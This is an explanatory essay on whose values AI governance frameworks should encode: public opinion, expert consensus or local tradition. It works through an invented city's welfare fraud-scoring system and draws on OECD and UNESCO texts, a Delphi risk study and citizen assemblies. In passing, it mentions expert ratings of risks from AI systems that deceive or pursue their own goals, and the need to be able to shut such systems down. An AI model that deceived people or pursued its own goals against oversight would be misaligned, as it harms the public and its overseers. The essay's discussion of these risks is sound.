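# Whose values an AI governance framework should encode: public opinion, expert consensus and local context

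## What it means for AI rules to encode someone's values

An AI governance framework is the set of principles, rules and procedures that a public body, such as a city, national government or group of states, uses to decide how people may build, buy or use artificial intelligence in its territory. Many frameworks start from a principle set, a published list of general values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. These lists are much alike, but people agree less about how to turn "fairness" into an instruction that an official or engineer can follow. *What Do We Want From AI?* (Nelson, 2026) gives the example of hiring and college admissions in the United States, where everyone supports fairness but people still fight over affirmative action. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide whose idea of fairness it should follow. Political philosophers asked the same question about laws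 in general long before it came up for AI.

### A city and a fraud score

Take an invented city, Averley. Every year 10,000 households apply there for income support, and about 200 of the applications contain deliberate false statements. Investigators can ring employers, ask for bank statements and visit homes, and the first payment waits until they finish. A software firm offers a system that gives each application a risk score. The council has to decide whether the score may select the households that investigators look into and, if so, where to put the cut-off. Suppose the firm's tests give these results:

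| Policy | Households investigated | Frauds found | Frauds missed | Honest households investigated | Applications classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 850 | 91.0% |
| High cut-off | 300 | 90 | 110 | 210 | 96.8% |
| Investigate nobody | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |

Investigating nobody would class the largest share of applications correctly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. A skin cancer app may advertise 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well by telling everyone they are healthy. Accuracy in this sense treats a missed fraud and a wrongly suspected family as equally bad. Moving from the high cut-off to the low one finds 60 more frauds and sends investigators to 640 more honest households, nearly eleven for each extra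 fraud. Better software would reduce the number of honest households investigated for each fraud found, but the council would still have to decide how many to accept.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that when courts use risk scores to decide whom to detain, the cut-off reflects how the decision-maker weighs needless detention against the danger of release. Needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, and philosophers have no settled method for weighing the risk of a rights violation against the risk of a harm.

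Besides setting the cut-off, Averley's council must decide whether fair treatment means using one cut-off for every applicant or ensuring that honest people in every district run the same risk of wrongful suspicion. It must also decide whether the system may use nationality, address, old debts or a child's school record. Someone must settle who can appeal, to whom, and whether the city pays while an appeal is pending.

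Technical wording still leaves these choices to be made. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four value-laden choices in applying this phrase: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what score is good enough. Even the choice of test data involves values, because a test set with few women from one ethnic minority can hide a high error rate for those women. The Act does not define an appropriate level. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect these to deal mostly with procedure and to leave the hard choices to the companies that supply the systems, most of which are allowed to assess their own compliance. If Averley copied the phrase into its own ordinance without adding detail, the software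 firm's engineers would decide how much weight to give a wrongful suspicion, perhaps without noticing.

The same principle can produce opposite rules. One councillor thinks fairness means officials should not know an applicant's nationality, and would keep it out of the city's records. Another would require the city to record it, because otherwise nobody can check whether honest immigrants come under suspicion more often than honest citizens. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes a similar split over the idea that all people have equal standing. Utilitarians take it to mean counting each person's happiness and pain equally, and some egalitarians take it to mean exposing everyone to equal risk. In Averley, a utilitarian might well favour the risk score if it catches more fraud with fewer visits,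 while such an egalitarian has a reason to choose whom to visit at random.

### Four questions

If the council asked residents what they wanted and did what they said, it would still have to make ethical choices. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) examined a similar proposal for machines, that designers should build AI to act on the aggregate ethical views of society. He argues that society has many aggregate views rather than one, and that the one that emerges depends on decisions about standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Public rules also require a decision about authority (who may impose the result on people who reject it).

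Somebody has to make Baum's three decisions before the consultation starts. A vote can change who votes next time, but only existing voters take part in it. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. F. G. Whelan, whom Tännsjö quotes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, concluded the same about democracy in general, since a method of group decision presupposes a group and so cannot settle who belongs to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) follows Baum on this point.

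Baum thinks this weakens the case for aggregating people's views and strengthens the case for choosing an ethical view in advance, although he grants that a fixed view raises some of the same problems, such as whether to count future generations. His argument applies less strongly to a city than to a software designer, because a council already has an electorate, a constitution and courts, and so does not have to invent a procedure. Averley's existing rules determine who may vote in its next election, but not whether those voters are the right people to decide how the city treats welfare applicants.

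### Standing

Averley's voters are the obvious people to include, since the council answers to them. Foreign nationals who live in the city and claim income support may have no vote, and neither do children who live on the payments. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and suspects that leaving them out does limited damage as long as their parents are included. The system could also affect people elsewhere, such as a grandmother abroad who depends on money that an applicant sends home, or residents of the next town, where the firm will sell the same system. It could also affect people who apply in fifteen years, when the scores may still be based on today's investigation records. Baum worries most about future people, because the living tend to discount their interests and nobody can survey them. Someone would have to choose a proxy to speak for them.

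The best-known general answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The idea goes back to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all similarly must have the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he also listed its awkward consequences. A city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning, people who pay more tax might claim more say, and Latin Americans might claim a vote in United States elections. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, accepts the drastic version, in which everyone in the world gets a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them.

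The all-subjected principle, a rival to the all-affected principle, gives influence to the people whom an authority commands. Both principles include Averley's foreign applicants, who must answer the investigators' questions, but only the all-affected principle includes the grandmother.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects both as general rules. Rejected suitors have no vote on whom someone marries, and job candidates do not sit on the hiring committee, however much the outcome affects them. She thinks affected interests matter more often to how people should decide, as something to take into account, than to who should decide. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further. It examines five reasons for the principle, including fairness and protecting people's interests, and finds all of them deficient. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use that survives much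 of this criticism. The principle can serve as a warning that something may have gone wrong, and should be examined, when a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it. The warning would clearly apply to Averley's applicants, who have no vote.

There is evidence that leaving out the people an AI system affects would change the answer about how it should be used. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 987 Americans to choose between a civil servant and an AI program that would decide welfare claims one to six weeks faster, with 5 to 30% more false rejections. On average, people answering for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections for each week saved. Welfare claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in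 all 36 combinations of speed and error rate, though the average gap was small, at 5.9 points on a 100-point scale.

Other participants had to answer as if they belonged to the opposite group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants misjudged non-claimants by nearly as much. In a larger British study that offered money for accurate guesses, the claimants' error nearly disappeared, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. So a well-meaning council of people who have never claimed welfare could misjudge claimants' views when acting on their behalf.

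### Measurement

People do not have one consistent set of values that a researcher can measure. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. She seems to value speed if a researcher records her driving, but clean air if the researcher gives her a questionnaire. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which the estimated annual discount rates ranged from minus 6% to infinity. Some of that variation came from differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from the method used to estimate the rates.

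The results of the welfare experiments also depended on the options offered. In a third study, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans choose between two AI programs, with no option of a civil servant. This time, claimants and non-claimants gave errors fairly similar weight, and claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. A council might conclude from the earlier studies alone that claimants want human officials, and from the third that they would accept a slower program.

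It also matters when people are asked for their views. Public opinion is what a population says without preparation, and considered judgement is what people conclude after receiving information and discussing it. Nelson prefers considered judgement because it is less likely to shift quickly. Baum is warier of discussion because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members.

### Aggregation

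Suppose Averley's residents resemble the American sample, in which about a fifth claimed welfare. If everyone's answer counts equally, the city's average is about 1.2 points from the typical non-claimant's answer and 4.7 points from the typical claimant's. If the two groups count equally, the same data give an average midway between them. Baum points out that giving each person equal weight, though appealing, can let a majority override a minority's interests, and that the United States Senate gives every state two seats partly to protect the small ones.

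The council could also weigh how strongly people feel, but it would need a way to compare one person's intensity with another's. That comparison fails when people hold values they refuse to trade. A resident who thinks the city must never investigate an honest family will not accept any benefit in exchange. Even if the council uses only rankings, different voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots.

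Some procedures aggregate people's values even though no one chose a method for doing so. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and a small, persistent group taught it obscenities. A public hearing has a similar defect when the same twenty people attend every month. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) adds that people may try to shift a society's aggregate values in order to bias the AI systems that follow them.

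### Authority

Once Averley has an answer, somebody needs the authority to make it binding on the people who opposed it. That could be the council, a national parliament, a regulator or a court. Valentini separates three easily confused questions: who should decide, how they should decide, and what the right decision is. Even the right body following the right procedure can make the wrong decision.

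Whether people had a say in a decision also doesn't determine whether it has authority over them. Valentini imagines a neighbourhood that votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. One resident could have voted but never cared about the scheme and did not vote. It seems odd to think that merely being offered a vote obliges that resident to pay. Conversely, a teacher has the authority to set an exam without polling the pupils. In Averley, the council could be free to ignore a consultation in which applicants had full standing, and unelected judges could strike the rule down.

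Valentini doubts that any single principle determines who should have authority. She argues that it depends on the purpose of the practice, the rights at stake and what is feasible. Her example is the Brexit referendum, in which she could not vote because she was an Italian living in Britain. This troubled her more than having no vote for the American president, though she thought the presidency affected her more. She argues that including long-term European residents would have been easy, and that they had moved to Britain on terms that one side was now changing. She concedes that the second point is arguable, since every member state could always leave. Averley's existing claimants could make a similar complaint if the city began scoring them under rules that did not exist when they applied.

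### What people value and what a rule should say

A well-run survey establishes a fact about a population. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) warn in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that "values" can mean either what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which they cannot. The fact that few people are honest, for example, does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. Philosophers call this mistaken inference the naturalistic fallacy, or deriving an "ought" from an "is".

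Suppose 70% of Averley's residents want investigators to start with the district where most recent immigrants live. The council needs another premise to turn that preference into a rule, such as "the city should do what most residents want", which is a value claim that people can reject. Kim and colleagues reject the equivalent premise for machines, because people regularly behave badly and whole societies have condoned slavery. Leaving offensive questions out of the survey does not solve the problem. The Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of judgements about whom a driverless car should spare, did not ask about race. Kim and colleagues call that omission an ethical choice by the designers, and say it also made the results a less accurate picture of the culture.

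A recorded preference is also ambiguous. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a person's choice of one option over another might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to game the result. On this account, more data of the same kind cannot settle what people *ought* to choose. Follow-up questions can at least filter out choices based on a misunderstanding.

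Expert agreement is also a fact about what some people think, so it does not by itself show what is right. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that the way a question is worded can sway philosophers' moral intuitions too. They still argue that, in a democracy, a policy's fit with public preferences is one reason in its favour, which other reasons can override, and that it should weigh more where reasonable people disagree about the ethics. In the British welfare study, telling participants that rejected applicants could appeal to a human official made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. Averley could fairly conclude from this that promising appeals will not make the system popular, but not that applicants have no right to appeal.

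There are four competing positions on whose values an AI governance framework should encode. The first is that public bodies should adopt principles that experts and international organisations have developed. The second is that the rules should follow what the public wants. The third is that local communities should govern AI close to where people use it, following their own moral traditions. The fourth is that a short list of requirements should bind everyone, and each jurisdiction should decide the rest.

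## The case for principles written by experts and international bodies

Suppose the firm that sells Averley its fraud score is based abroad and sells the same software in thirty countries. People who want experts and international bodies to write the principles see little sense in every city deciding for itself what such a firm must prove. A city of Averley's size might also fail to get the firm to comply, because the firm can sell elsewhere. The firm could not easily give up thirty countries that all demand the same tests. Some risks cross borders even when the software does not. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give cyberattacks and disinformation as examples, and note that most current legislation applies only within countries.

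Residents may also be unable to see that a system is failing. One of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted described a formula that hospitals use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants more often than others. A patient on the waiting list cannot discover this from experience, because detecting it takes statistical training and many patients' records. Residents at a public meeting could vote to keep the formula without knowing that it leads to deaths.

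On rights, supporters worry instead about what a majority might knowingly choose. If 70% of Averley's residents want investigators to start with the immigrant district, a right against discrimination is supposed to stop them. It would protect very little if the same 70% could vote it away. The Toronto Declaration of 2018, by Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now, therefore applied existing international law on equality to machine learning. This is a strong argument for putting some matters beyond a local vote, but a national constitution could do that too, and the argument does not establish that AI experts should decide which matters to protect.

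Supporters also point out that experts and institutions in many countries have already written down much the same values.

### What the principle sets have in common

Most sets of AI principles were published after 2016, when fears about lost jobs, biased software and misuse were growing. Governments appointed expert committees, and companies such as Google and SAP published principles of their own. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents to find out whether a global agreement was emerging. Private companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, international organisations, charities and professional bodies. They sorted the contents into eleven principles. Five appeared in more than half of the documents, but what each one required varied between documents.

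| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Where the documents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, uses of data, known limitations or money invested |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to rely on technical standards, audits, rights of appeal or a more diverse workforce |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or weigh it against benefits |
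| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, designers, institutions or the industry should answer for harm, and whether an AI system ever could |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it through software design, more research or law |

The other six were beneficence, meaning doing good (41 documents), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). No principle appeared in all 84 documents.

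Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to carry them out. Some of these differences depended on who had written the document. For example, data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits as a route to transparency, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. The principles can also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who have more control over their data can refuse to supply it. The lists rarely help a council that has to choose between reducing bias and giving people that control.

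Of the 84 documents, 53 came from the United States (20), the United Kingdom (14), and the European Union's institutions and other member states (19). No African or South American country had issued one of its own, although some belonged to international bodies that had. Jobin and colleagues worried that richer countries were shaping the debate at the expense of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

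Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, identified 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries, written in five languages. The most common principles were much the same as in earlier work, with the addition of reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of documents. The order varied slightly by region. In Asia, doing good and avoiding harm displaced accountability from the top five. The United States accounted for 29% of the documents, and Africa for only one. Corrêa and colleagues attributed this partly to their methods, because they read only European languages and counted only documents that looked like guidelines. The count therefore left out the data protection laws that seventeen African states already had.

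*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examines 100 documents, chosen partly for their geographical spread, that cover 29 countries on six continents. Transparency was again the most cited principle. In one of the few African documents, the South African institute Research ICT Africa recommended that Africans define their own values for AI and align their frameworks with those values.

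How much agreement researchers find among guidelines depends partly on how they group the terms. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares earlier reviews. Hagendorff's review found three shared principles in 22 guidelines, while an earlier review by Zeng and colleagues found ten in 27. A group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi arrived at five, none called privacy or accountability, two of Hagendorff's three.

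The same word can also cover opposite policies. Corrêa and colleagues mention two documents from 2018 that both count as being about privacy. A Chinese white paper on AI standards accepts that AI may extract more information about people than they agreed to give, while an Indian discussion paper argues that people must learn enough about their data to give real consent. The agreement is still useful, because an official who proposes a secret scoring system has to explain why it departs from a value that nearly everyone has endorsed. But Averley could not use that agreement to decide where to put the cut-off.

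*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also reports little evidence that the lists have affected the design of AI systems, and cites surveys in which developers understood the ethical issues but felt pressure to put performance first. One likely reason is that few of the lists have legal force. Only 4.5% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read proposed binding rules.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

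Two international bodies turned principles like these into texts that governments formally adopted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, most of them rich democracies. Work on its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) began in May 2018, when an OECD committee agreed to set up an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee, whose members represent governments, then turned the group's paper into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation.

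The text has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; safety; and accountability. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output, so Averley could not just tell a family that the computer had picked them. The text also has commercial aims, including a stated hope that companies will compete on trustworthiness. That is a reasonable goal for an economic organisation, but not every community would include it in a statement of its values.

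The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in 2024, adding passages on misinformation, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that join are expected to do their best to follow it. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* lists Saudi Arabia as one of ten non-OECD states that have joined. The principles also guide the Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024 and has had 46 member countries since February 2026.

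UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership than the OECD. In 2020 its director-general appointed 24 experts from different regions to write a first draft, and UNESCO invited comments from governments and the public. Government representatives then negotiated the wording, and all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It contains ten principles and is more specific than the OECD's text in places, such as the provision that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is not binding either, although UNESCO helps countries assess how ready they are to apply it. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023, but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

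In both cases experts wrote a draft and governments decided what to do with it, which partly answers the complaint that nobody elected the experts. UNESCO's text also weakens the complaint that only rich countries took part, since African, Asian and Latin American governments negotiated it too. But a government's vote is weak evidence of what its people value, particularly where they cannot vote it out. For example, states that carry out mass surveillance approved a text that condemns it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has tried to give such commitments legal force. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first international treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which binds the states that ratify it.

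### How a Delphi study builds expert consensus

A committee can reach agreement because a senior member talks the most or because members want the meeting to end. The Delphi method is meant to avoid this. Researchers put the same questions to a panel several times, keep the answers anonymous, and show the panel its collective answers between rounds. Saeri and colleagues used this method to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination and fraud to systems that pursue their own goals.

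Panel members needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

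The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and other members' anonymous comments, and could change their answers. They did this again in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. On vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers reported consensus only if at least 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority chose the median itself.

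Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Assuming precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and four other risks also stayed above 10%: weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They agreed less about priorities, as only 26.8% named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their three greatest concerns.

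These probabilities are opinions, and may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often expect extreme outcomes more than people with good forecasting records do, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Anonymity can stop a famous professor from swaying the other members, but it cannot make up for a narrow panel. Of the 211 members whose region the researchers recorded, 43% were from North America and 36% from Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two, or just under 1%, were from Africa.

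The panel's disagreements are as informative as its averages. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes about who is vulnerable as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle them. Disputes about responsibility are largely about values. One expert argued that users should bear more blame than developers, since nobody holds knife manufacturers responsible for stabbings. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, arguing that platforms should answer for misinformation even though individuals share it. The two experts could agree on every fact about how software caused harm and still disagree about who should be held responsible.

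The researchers also made value judgments before any expert had answered a question. To fit many kinds of harm on one scale, they put a million deaths on the same level as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to a hundred million deaths. The scale had no column for harm to animals or to AI systems. Experts who think these choices are wrong can comment on them, but the ratings still depend on the researchers' choices.

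### Whether anyone is an expert in ethics

Knowledge of AI is therefore not enough to justify giving experts the last word on values. A defender of expert principles could reply that some people also know more about ethics. In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have more practice than most people in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and theories better, and can think about moral problems full time. He was answering C. D. Broad and others, who held that philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer replied that people who want to do the right thing still have to work out what it is by gathering the facts, seeing which ones matter, and guarding against their own interests, which takes time and skill.

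David Archard disagrees. In *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), he argues that philosophers cannot claim that ordinary people lack moral knowledge, because philosophers test their theories against common-sense morality, the basic rules by which ordinary people already live. They count it against a theory if it conflicts badly with those rules. Archard rejects the more usual argument that philosophers cannot be experts because they disagree so much with each other. He allows that they may be better at developing ordinary moral judgements into a complete theory, but he thinks that respect for autonomy and democracy should stop them from wanting others to defer to them.

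This may be a bigger concession to Singer than it seems. Anyone can understand the axioms of geometry, but it takes training to see what follows from them, and reasoning that starts from common sense can lead to conclusions far from it. People who already thought cruelty was wrong still needed arguments to see that slavery was indefensible. But many of those arguments came from enslaved people and preachers, so professors are not the only people with the skill Singer describes.

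Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training makes moral judgement more reliable. In a 2012 study they gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. One pair was about saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by switching it onto a track where it would kill one person or by pushing someone into its path. The order of the cases should not matter, but it influenced the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 study they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise in the issue the puzzle was about reduced the effect.

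Singer's supporters can say that a few minutes' work on a trolley puzzle is a poor guide to what a committee can do in a year, with colleagues reading its drafts. That seems right, but the advantage then comes from the procedure, which other people could also use. The order of the questions swayed non-philosophers as much as philosophers, so the experiments do not favour the public either. In any case, few of the people who write AI principles are moral philosophers. The OECD's group drew on governments, industry, trade unions and the technical community, and the Delphi panel did not require members to have any training in ethics.

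### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

David Estlund's objection would apply even if moral experts existed and everybody could recognise them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he separates three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which these are, and that those people should therefore rule. He is willing to grant the first two but denies that the third follows. He replies to the expert who claims authority, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know what someone should eat without being entitled to control their diet.

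Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will always have grounds to object to any proposed list of the wise. Educated people, for example, may share unidentified biases that could do more damage than their education does good. This is a fair worry about the Delphi panel, because more than two thirds of its members were men and nearly four fifths came from two continents. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether an opinion the members share comes from knowledge or from similar lives.

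The simplest reply is that the experts behind the OECD and UNESCO texts only give advice, which elected governments can amend or ignore. This reply works well for recommendations, but less well once the law relies on experts' judgements. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, technical standards help determine in practice what level of accuracy is "appropriate". A parliament can take back the power this gives experts, but a city such as Averley cannot.

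Jason Brennan's reply in *Against Democracy* (2016) is more combative. He agrees that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, just as a defendant has a complaint against a jury that ignored the evidence. If Averley's council bought the fraud score because it misunderstood the accuracy figure, the honest households under investigation would have a similar complaint. This is a good reason to require independent tests and technical advice before the council votes, but a weaker one for giving the decision to a panel, because someone would have to define competence, and reasonable people could object to that definition too.

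Another option, which Thomas Christiano suggests in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), is for citizens to choose society's aims and experts to work out how to achieve them. In Averley, statisticians would report what each cut-off would do, and the council would choose one. But technical work can contain unnoticed choices about aims, as the Delphi study's scale of harm did. Experts can reduce the problem by listing these choices and showing how the results change when somebody else makes them.

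Defenders of international rights can also ask Estlund's question of the majority, since being numerous does not obviously make anyone boss either. Estlund answers that a majority vote does not rank any citizen's judgement above another's, so nobody has to accept that they are less wise than their neighbours. But this answer applies only to people who have a vote, so it does not cover Averley's foreign applicants, who have none.

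## The case for following the public

Estlund explains why citizens need not defer to experts, but his argument doesn't show that a rule should reflect what citizens want. Supporters of public authorship argue for this using an old idea, found in Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), that people who must obey a law stay free only if they helped make it. Averley's residents pay for the fraud score, and any of them might one day lose a job and apply for income support. If the council copied its cut-off from foreign experts, it would wrong the residents even if the number was sensible, because strangers would have decided how much suspicion they must put up with. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, call this the intrinsic value of participation, as opposed to its usefulness in producing better software.

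Experts also have interests of their own. Private companies wrote nearly a quarter of the 84 principle sets in the 2019 review. Ter-Minassian (*Democratizing AI Governance*, 2025) argues that wider participation could dilute the influence of those who profit most from AI, and complains that civil society was largely shut out of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Academics may have less money at stake, but they are unrepresentative of the public. Savulescu and colleagues point out that moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a handful of philosophers, so a government that relied on theory alone would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few".

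Supporters also expect people to trust and obey rules that match their preferences. There is some evidence about trust. Ter-Minassian cites an experiment by Arras and Braun in which inclusive consultation made regulation more legitimate. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, credits Taiwan's public consultation experiments, led by former digital minister Audrey Tang, with raising citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and had very few deaths in the first year of Covid-19, and either could explain much of the rise.

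The evidence on obedience is thinner. In surveys that Savulescu and colleagues describe, people said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required such cars to save the most lives, even if that meant sacrificing the passenger. That suggests people avoid a technology when they dislike its rules, which is not quite the same as breaking them. Averley's applicants can't choose another welfare office, though some who qualify might stop applying if they expected a visit from an investigator.

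Following the public may also mean relying on experts. Rose mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle guardrails for AI.

### Polls and public values

"What the public wants" can mean the opinions people give in a poll or the judgements they reach after deliberation. Polls are cheap, they can reach people who would never give up a weekend to deliberate, and no facilitator or other participant can steer the answers.

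The weakness of opinion surveys is that the same people can give conflicting answers. In the driverless car surveys, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in a crash. When researchers asked how willing they would be to buy one, on a scale up to 100, a car that protected them and their families scored 50 and a car that might sacrifice them scored 19. A government that wants to follow public opinion on this has to decide whether to go by what people think is best for society or by what they would buy for themselves.

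Nelson, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, looks for something steadier than public opinion. He borrows the idea of public values from the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, who defines them as the values that give a society a "normative consensus" about the rights and benefits citizens should have; what citizens owe to society, the state and one another; and the principles on which governments and policies should rest. These values appear in constitutions, major laws, court decisions, speeches and songs. They change slowly because they come out of long political struggle and compromise.

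Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens and found a good deal of consensus. Over 90% supported freedom of speech and religion, physical liberty, equal access to civil rights, gender equality, and physical safety. Over 80% supported privacy, access to health care, economic opportunity, and the protection of minority interests. Nelson expects many more goals would get over 90% support within a single state.

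These results come from a poll, so polls can reveal something about public values, and Nelson thinks pollsters should ask about those values more often. He objects to the usual kind of poll, which asks people to rate a policy proposal. Opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind those opinions tend to stay the same. Polls also don't help people understand the technology or find out where they agree with their neighbours. Nelson would therefore combine polls with public forums, scenario planning and, above all, deliberation, in which citizens have time to work out what they want and why.

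A list of public values looks rather like the principle sets that experts write, and Nelson admits that people disagree about what the values mean in particular cases. But his approach adds a different source of authority, the political history of one community, and a way to argue for specific rules. He argues, for example, that due process and equal rights require telling people when an automated process will make an important decision about them and letting them appeal to a human. In the British welfare experiment, the promise of an appeal swayed hardly anyone. A council guided by that result might drop appeals to save money, while one that followed public values would keep them.

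### Citizen deliberation at world level

Some supporters of deliberation want to use it for the whole world, though it is easiest to picture in one town or county, like the civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for citizens chosen by lot to help govern AI, and three years later a campaign supports the idea.

Citizens' Track on AI aims to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. In July 2026 it reported on the launch of its white paper and on events in Geneva, and at the end of the month it published recommendations for the next round of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other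 groups discuss AI. In September it ran workshops online and in American cities to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies. For now, a citizens' track would be advising a forum that can't make binding law, but it could still put questions on the agenda that diplomats would rather avoid.

Tang has become one of the best-known advocates of such assemblies. Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang in October for *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* and began from the gap Nelson describes: demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals at different levels of government. Two weeks earlier, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) had made the more ambitious argument that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity, and independent of AI companies and national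 governments, could help slow the development of the most powerful systems.

Landemore and Tang base their reasoning on Rousseau's parable of a group of hunters. If everyone keeps to their post, they catch a stag and eat for days. If one of them runs after a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the rest. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies, and behind them the United States and China, are in this position. All would do better with a slower and safer pace, but each fears that the others will race ahead. They need assurance, which takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and judge by the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

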